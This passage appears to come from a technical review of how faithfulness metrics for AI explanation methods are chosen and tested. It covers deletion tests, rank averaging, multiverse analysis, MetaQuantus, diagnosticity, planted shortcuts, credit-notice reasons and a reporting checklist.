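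The case is extreme because, with these parameters, model A answers 80% of problems correctly and model B only 2.5%. Few evaluators would therefore compare the two on correct answers alone. Pan and Pan also varied the accuracy of reasoning without a shortcut and compared model B with 39,999 possible rivals. When that accuracy was 0.1%, 40.6% of the rivals produced a reversal. At 5%, 3.6% of them did, and at 10%, only three rivals did.

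Their experiments do not test the reversal condition, since they detected no use of shortcuts in the main runs. Among four models with imperfect accuracy, deepseek-v4-pro ranked first over all traces, with 55.5%. Over only the traces with correct answers, it ranked third with 57.9%, behind two models with 58.6% and 58.1%. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

The experiments are also weaker evidence about written reasoning than the analysis suggests. The intervention changed a value in the arithmetic problem and gave the model the altered problem as a new task. The model passed if it solved that problem. A model would do better on altered versions of problems it had solved even if its written reasoning had no connection with its answers. The identity still holds, but the 7.4 points may not carry over to tests that edit the reasoning itself.

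### A threshold that did not matter

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), a setting had almost no effect. At each step of a model's reasoning, they estimate from its internal activations the probability it assigns to the correct answer, and count the model as committed when that probability exceeds a threshold. Their score is the share of steps at which this label matches whether the text has already stated the answer.

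Li and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 in their main analysis and repeated it with nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, on eight models and seven benchmarks. The mean score stayed between 0.5555 and 0.5578, and the ranking of the models was the same at every threshold. The researchers left out a ninth model, Gemma 3 27B, because the way it limits its logits distorted the results at every threshold.

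Changing the threshold changes a step's label only if the step's probability lies between the old and new values. The stable scores suggest that few steps had probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, or that the label changes cancelled out. Either way, a reader can disregard the choice of threshold for these eight models, although the sweep did not vary how the probability was estimated or what counted as stating the answer.

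## Ways to limit or disclose the effect of these choices

Better baselines and normalised scores remove some reversals, but an evaluator still has several defensible settings and no proof that one of them is right. The evaluator can average over those settings, report all of them, test the metric itself, or narrow the choice based on the explanation's purpose.

### Averaging ranks over settings

After its search for settings that favour one method, *From Flexibility to Manipulation* proposes a defence called Mean Resilience Rank. The evaluator ranks all M methods under every admissible setting, from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest, and averages the results:

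Mean Resilience Rank = 1/|A| × Σ (rank under setting a) / M, summed over all settings a in the list A.

A lower deletion area is better, so a lower average rank is also better. With three methods, the ranks in each setting are 0, ⅓ and ⅔. The table gives the average ranks over the 18 settings of the search, with the spread for all four datasets combined.

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet | All |
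|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.14 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Saliency | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 ± 0.30 |

Saliency has the worst average on every dataset, although it ranked first on three of the four under the base setting. An author who reported only the base setting would have recommended the method that does worst overall. The gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is tiny compared with the spread, so the table doesn't show which of the two is better.

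Some of the printed figures cannot be right. The three values must sum to 1 on each dataset unless there are ties, but they sum to 0.91 on PneumoniaMNIST. LRP's entry there should probably be 0.30. The paper also gives LRP a spread of 0.00 on FashionMNIST, which would mean it came second under every setting, but it came last under the base setting. LRP still has the best overall average if its PneumoniaMNIST entry is 0.30.

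The average depends on which settings the evaluator includes. Suppose method A wins whenever noise replaces the pixels and method B wins whenever blur does. A list with two kinds of noise and one blur gives an average of 0.17 for A and 0.33 for B. A list with one kind of noise and two strengths of blur swaps these values. Both lists look reasonable, so someone who knew the results could pick the one that favors a preferred method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* acknowledges that building the list takes expertise and that a badly chosen list could make manipulation easier.

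It also concedes that the ranks depend on which methods are compared. Suppose A beats B under three settings and loses under two, so A has the better average rank. Now add a method C that comes last under the first three settings and between B and A under the other two. Counting from 0 for the best, A's ranks become 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2, which sum to 4, while B's become 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 3. B now has the better average, although A's and B's scores have not changed.

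### Reporting every defensible setting

A multiverse analysis reports a separate result for each defensible combination of settings instead of an average. Steegen and colleagues introduced the name in 2016, in a paper whose analyses each covered 120 to 210 combinations. According to Rohrer and colleagues, some later studies have run thousands or even billions of combinations.

Rohrer and colleagues argue that the value of a multiverse depends on its purpose. It works well as a criticism because it shows that equally ordinary choices could have produced other results. It can also persuade readers that a result is solid, but only if they accept the list of settings. For example, one team analysed three datasets in many ways and found only a small association between teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology. Critics rejected some of the team's choices, ran their own version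 on the same data and found a substantial negative association between girls' well-being and social media use.

Their most serious objection concerns multiverses meant to answer a research question. If the analyses estimate different quantities, there is no reason to expect them to agree, and the variation is a poor measure of uncertainty. In one case they describe, results seemed to vary widely across a published multiverse. In a reanalysis that first fixed the quantity of interest, much of that variation came from models that were not justified for estimating it. A multiverse that mixed comprehensiveness with sufficiency would have this fault, because the two test different claims.

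### A small multiverse for a deletion test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether method A or method B better identifies the patches whose removal lowers a classifier's output. The classifier has two classes and the image has four patches. The evaluator accepts three ways to fill a removed patch (grey, blur and an average of neighbouring pixels), two stopping points (after removing half the patches or all of them) and two output scales (probability and logit), which makes 12 combinations. The example uses invented probabilities for the original class after each removal, shown below.

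| Filling | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Blur | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Neighbours | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 |

The next table gives B's mean output minus A's. Since lower outputs are better, a positive number means that A wins.

| Filling | Half, probability | Half, logit | All, probability | All, logit |
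|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.050 | 0.14 | −0.050 | −0.38 |
| Blur | 0.050 | 0.27 | −0.025 | −0.08 |
| Neighbours | −0.050 | −0.20 | −0.075 | −0.35 |

B wins 8 of the 12 comparisons, but this doesn't mean B has a two-thirds probability of being better, because the combinations aren't independent and need not be equally likely to be right. Rohrer and colleagues pass on a warning about this "illusion of probability". Here the output scale never changes the winner, so including both scales counts every result twice.

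The stopping point is different because it changes what the test measures. Stopping halfway tests whether a method finds the most important patches, while removing everything tests its whole ranking. The evaluator should therefore split the table in two. B has the better whole ranking with every filling. For the top half, the winner depends on the filling, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better.

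This multiverse takes little extra computation. 21 model runs per image are enough, because both stopping points and both scales use the same altered images and only the fillings add runs. A real study would repeat this over many images and give each difference a margin of error.

### Fixing the settings in advance

An author can publish the settings before running the comparison, a practice psychologists call preregistration. This stops the author from trying several settings and reporting only the best one.

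Fixing the settings in advance also helps with a multiverse analysis. An author who had seen the table above could drop the neighbour filling as "unrealistic", and A would then win every comparison for the top half. Rohrer and colleagues point out that, without preregistration, researchers could decide which analyses count as equivalent based on whether they support the preferred result. The plan should therefore fix both the claim and the list of settings.

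A setting fixed in advance can still be a bad one, such as filling removed pixels with black when the digits are on a black background. The author can check for such faults without looking at the ranking, for example by removing random pixels and seeing whether the output changes. A harder problem is that registration may come after the results are known. A psychologist who registers a plan usually hasn't collected the data yet, but the model and images used to evaluate explanations are often public, so an evaluator could run the whole comparison privately and then register the settings that worked.

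### Testing whether a metric is consistent

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, turn the question around and evaluate the metrics. Their framework, MetaQuantus, checks that a metric's scores hardly change under weak noise and do change under strong noise:

1. Add noise to the image, or multiply the model's weights by random factors. Weak noise must leave the predicted class unchanged, and strong noise must change it.
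2. Compute new explanations and score them with the metric, repeating this several times.
3. For weak noise, compare the old and new scores with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, whose p-value is high when the scores have not shifted. Also record how often each attribution method keeps its rank.
4. For strong noise, use 1 minus the p-value, so that a clear shift counts as good. Also record how often the score gets worse.
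5. Average the four results into one number between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

With three attribution methods on ImageNet, pixel flipping scored 0.698 and faithfulness correlation scored 0.480. Most of this gap comes from tests of how noise affects the methods' ranks and from how the metrics respond to strong noise. Under weak noise, methods kept their rank about 71% of the time with pixel flipping and 34% of the time with faithfulness correlation, which is about what chance would give, since three methods in random order would keep their rank a third of the time.

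Faithfulness correlation's score of 0.480 is only slightly better than chance. A metric that returned random numbers would average about 0.5 on each of the two p-value tests, 0.33 on keeping ranks and 0.5 on getting worse, for an overall score of about 0.46. The p-value test under weak noise also does little to distinguish metrics, because it detects a shift in one direction but not random scatter. Both metrics scored about 0.52 on it.

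Pixel flipping's reaction to strong noise also needs to be interpreted with some caution. Strong noise is defined as noise that changes the predicted class, so the original class will usually start with a lower output. The area under that class's deletion curve can therefore change a great deal regardless of which pixels the explanation marks.

Hedström and colleagues say that the framework tests reliability (whether a metric gives consistent results) and not validity (whether it measures what it should), because testing validity would require knowing the correct explanations. For example, sparseness scored 0.636 on ImageNet, well above faithfulness correlation, even though it measures only how concentrated the attribution scores are, not faithfulness.

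Hedström and colleagues use MetaQuantus to choose a metric's settings, although it is better at ruling out settings than at approving them. Choosing settings this way gives an evaluator a rule that does not depend on which attribution method ranks first, provided the evaluator applies it before looking at the ranking.

### Comparing real explanations with random ones

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, test something closer to validity. They define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

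D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v).

Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so the study pairs a real one with random scores and assumes that the real one is better. It uses 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two models, BERT and a small convolutional network. The real explanations come from LIME, word omission (occlusion for text), gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients.

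| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (correlation as words return) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with single-word removal | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

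Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they have high diagnosticity and need few model runs. The score in the last row is far below chance mostly because of ties, which count as failures. Removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually score zero.

Even on comprehensiveness, the random scores did equally well or better in about a quarter of the pairs, so the metric can mislead when used to judge the explanation of a single text. Averages over thousands of texts are much steadier.

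The main weakness is the assumption that a real explanation is more faithful than a random one. Chan and colleagues prove that if this assumption fails with probability at most ε, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most ε, but they don't measure ε. If random scores were truly more faithful in 20% of the pairs, a perfect metric would score only 80%, so 76.7% would be close to perfect. The assumption is also unsafe, because random scores matched or beat some real methods in experiments by Hooker and colleagues and by Huang and Chan.

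A resemblance between method and metric can also improve the test result. Word omission scores a word by removing it, and most of the metrics in the table remove words too. A metric that shares a method's errors will still distinguish that method from random scores. Beating random scores is also a weak requirement, because a published comparison usually involves two methods that both do so.

### Planting a known explanation

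An evaluator can avoid that assumption by building a model whose correct explanation is known. Bastings and colleagues tested attribution methods this way on text classifiers, using a protocol that Sarpong and Commey describe. As in Zhou and Shah's test, the evaluator plants words that give away the label, checks that the trained model uses them, and then sees whether a method ranks them near the top. The check is essential because a model can ignore a shortcut in its dataset. Hedström and colleagues warn that even in purpose-built datasets, the explanation labels may not match how the model decides.

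The evaluator can use the same model to test a metric by writing one explanation that ranks the planted word first and another that ranks it last, then counting how often the metric gives the first one the better score. Repeating this for each baseline and stopping point would show which settings fail. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends this measure, called diagnosticity, to written explanations by editing models so that the faithful explanation is known. In its example, a model correctly answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it relies on her being a singer, so a faithful explanation has to mention that she is a singer.

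Passing a test with a planted shortcut is weak evidence if the test is too easy. In the earlier linear model with weights (2, 1) and input (1, 3), feature 2 was more important with a baseline of 0, and feature 1 was more important with a baseline of −2. If the evaluator plants a shortcut by raising the first weight to 10, removing features 1 and 2 separately lowers the output by 10 and 3 with the first baseline, and by 30 and 5 with the second. Feature 1 now ranks first with either baseline, so both pass, and the result gives no reason to prefer one over the other for the original model.

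A planted test is more informative when a metric fails it than when it passes. A metric that misses one dominant word will hardly do better when a model relies a little on each of twenty words. To learn more from a pass, the evaluator could plant several weak or redundant features, but the correct explanation would then be open to dispute again, as it was with features a and b, where sufficiency and comprehensiveness gave opposite rankings.

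Mosaics of photographs, such as those of Fresz and colleagues, avoid the need to train a special model, but their known answer is only approximate. A low score may mean that the explanation is poor or that the model relied on the wrong photographs. Fresz and colleagues therefore advise reading the scores together with the model's accuracy.

### Choosing settings to suit the explanation's use

None of these tests shows which claim an explanation should make. Shanklin and colleagues, whose framework separates a metric's comparisons, assessment and aggregation, base that choice on the setting where people use the explanation. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored.

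To choose the reasons listed in a notice, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed grouping related features into factors, such as credit history, and comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Shapley values divide the difference in the model's log-odds of default among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

The reference profile, which is this method's baseline, can change the notice. Suppose the log-odds of default rise by 0.04 for each percentage point of available credit used and fall by 0.2 for each year of credit history. The applicant uses 90% of their available credit and has a two-year history.

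| Reference profile | Share for credit use | Share for short history | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely approved: 50%, 8 years | 1.6 | 1.2 | Credit use |
| Strong applicant: 30%, 15 years | 2.4 | 2.6 | Short history |

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval boundary. The notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, partly to show applicants where they fell short. The official interpretation also gives the example of a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of each feature.

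This is a good argument, though the rules allow more methods than it may suggest. The official interpretation does not require any single method, and its second example compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. The purpose of the notice therefore supports a reference near the boundary more strongly than the rules do.

The setting helps less when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender had recorded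 the credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

A comprehensiveness test would lead to a different notice. Replacing both missed payments and inquiries with reference values lowers the log-odds by 5.5, while replacing missed payments and credit use lowers them by 7. But measuring each factor's effect alone doesn't work in general, because when two factors are redundant, it would leave out both.

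Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, but the educational purpose favours naming whatever the applicant could most usefully correct. They also leave the assessment and aggregation for later work. Only some of the choices have a clear justification, even in a setting with written rules and a stated purpose. A benchmark of image classifiers usually has no particular user, so an evaluator has far less basis for choosing.

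### What a paper should report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for authors and reviewers, which they do not present as an agreed standard. The first three items specify the model and output to be explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. The next four cover the attribution method's treatment of absent features, its path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties it satisfies, and its approximation error and random seeds. The last three cover a check that the explanation depends on the model or its training data, at least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known ways the method can fail.

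The checklist covers the settings of the attribution method in detail but those of the metric much less fully. One of its two worked examples explains an image classifier with Integrated Gradients and reports an insertion area of 0.74. The example gives the baseline and number of steps for Integrated Gradients, which would let a reader reproduce the explanation. It omits the starting image, step size and output scale of the insertion test, which the reader would need to reproduce the score.

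A paper that ranks explanation methods by faithfulness should therefore also report:

- the claim under test, such as "removing the ten highest-ranked words lowers the probability of the predicted class";
- what replaces a removed feature, the size of the units and steps, where removal stops, and whether the order uses signed or absolute scores;
- the output, the formula for the score, the order of normalising and averaging, and any tolerance or rule for ties;
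- the score of random explanations under the same settings, and how much the difference between methods varies from input to input;
- which settings the authors tried, when they chose the final ones, and the ranking under the others;
- any advantage the metric gives to one method, such as a shared baseline or training on the same score.

Most of this fits in a table and requires no new experiments. Reporting the ranking under other settings takes more computation, but an author can start with the choices most likely to matter, such as how removed parts of an image are filled in.

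Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, repeated a faithfulness test with five random seeds and got a stable result. The seeds matter because SHAP here needs a random sample of background data. The study explains a neural network that forecasts grocery sales, using a random sample of 30 from 174,685 series, each the sales history of one item in one shop. The score is the gap between the curve for removing inputs in order of importance and the curve for removing them in random order.

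| Test | Gap over five seeds | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.216 to 0.263 | 0.00011 |
| Insertion | 0.269 to 0.284 | 0.0044 |

The attribution order beat random order on both tests with every seed, so a lucky background sample does not explain the result. Kechyn also reports that the standard deviation of the gap across series was 0.24 for deletion, about as large as the average gap, and 0.44 for insertion, larger than the average gap. The order is therefore informative on average, but it may not be very informative for a particular item in a particular shop.

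The five repeated runs varied only SHAP's background sample and kept the metric's baseline, step size and output fixed. The test also seems to have scored SHAP's ranking of individual inputs, while the paper's main proposal is a different method, which divides a forecast among groups of inputs. Readers can see both limits because Kechyn states what the seeds changed and how the test ranked the inputs.
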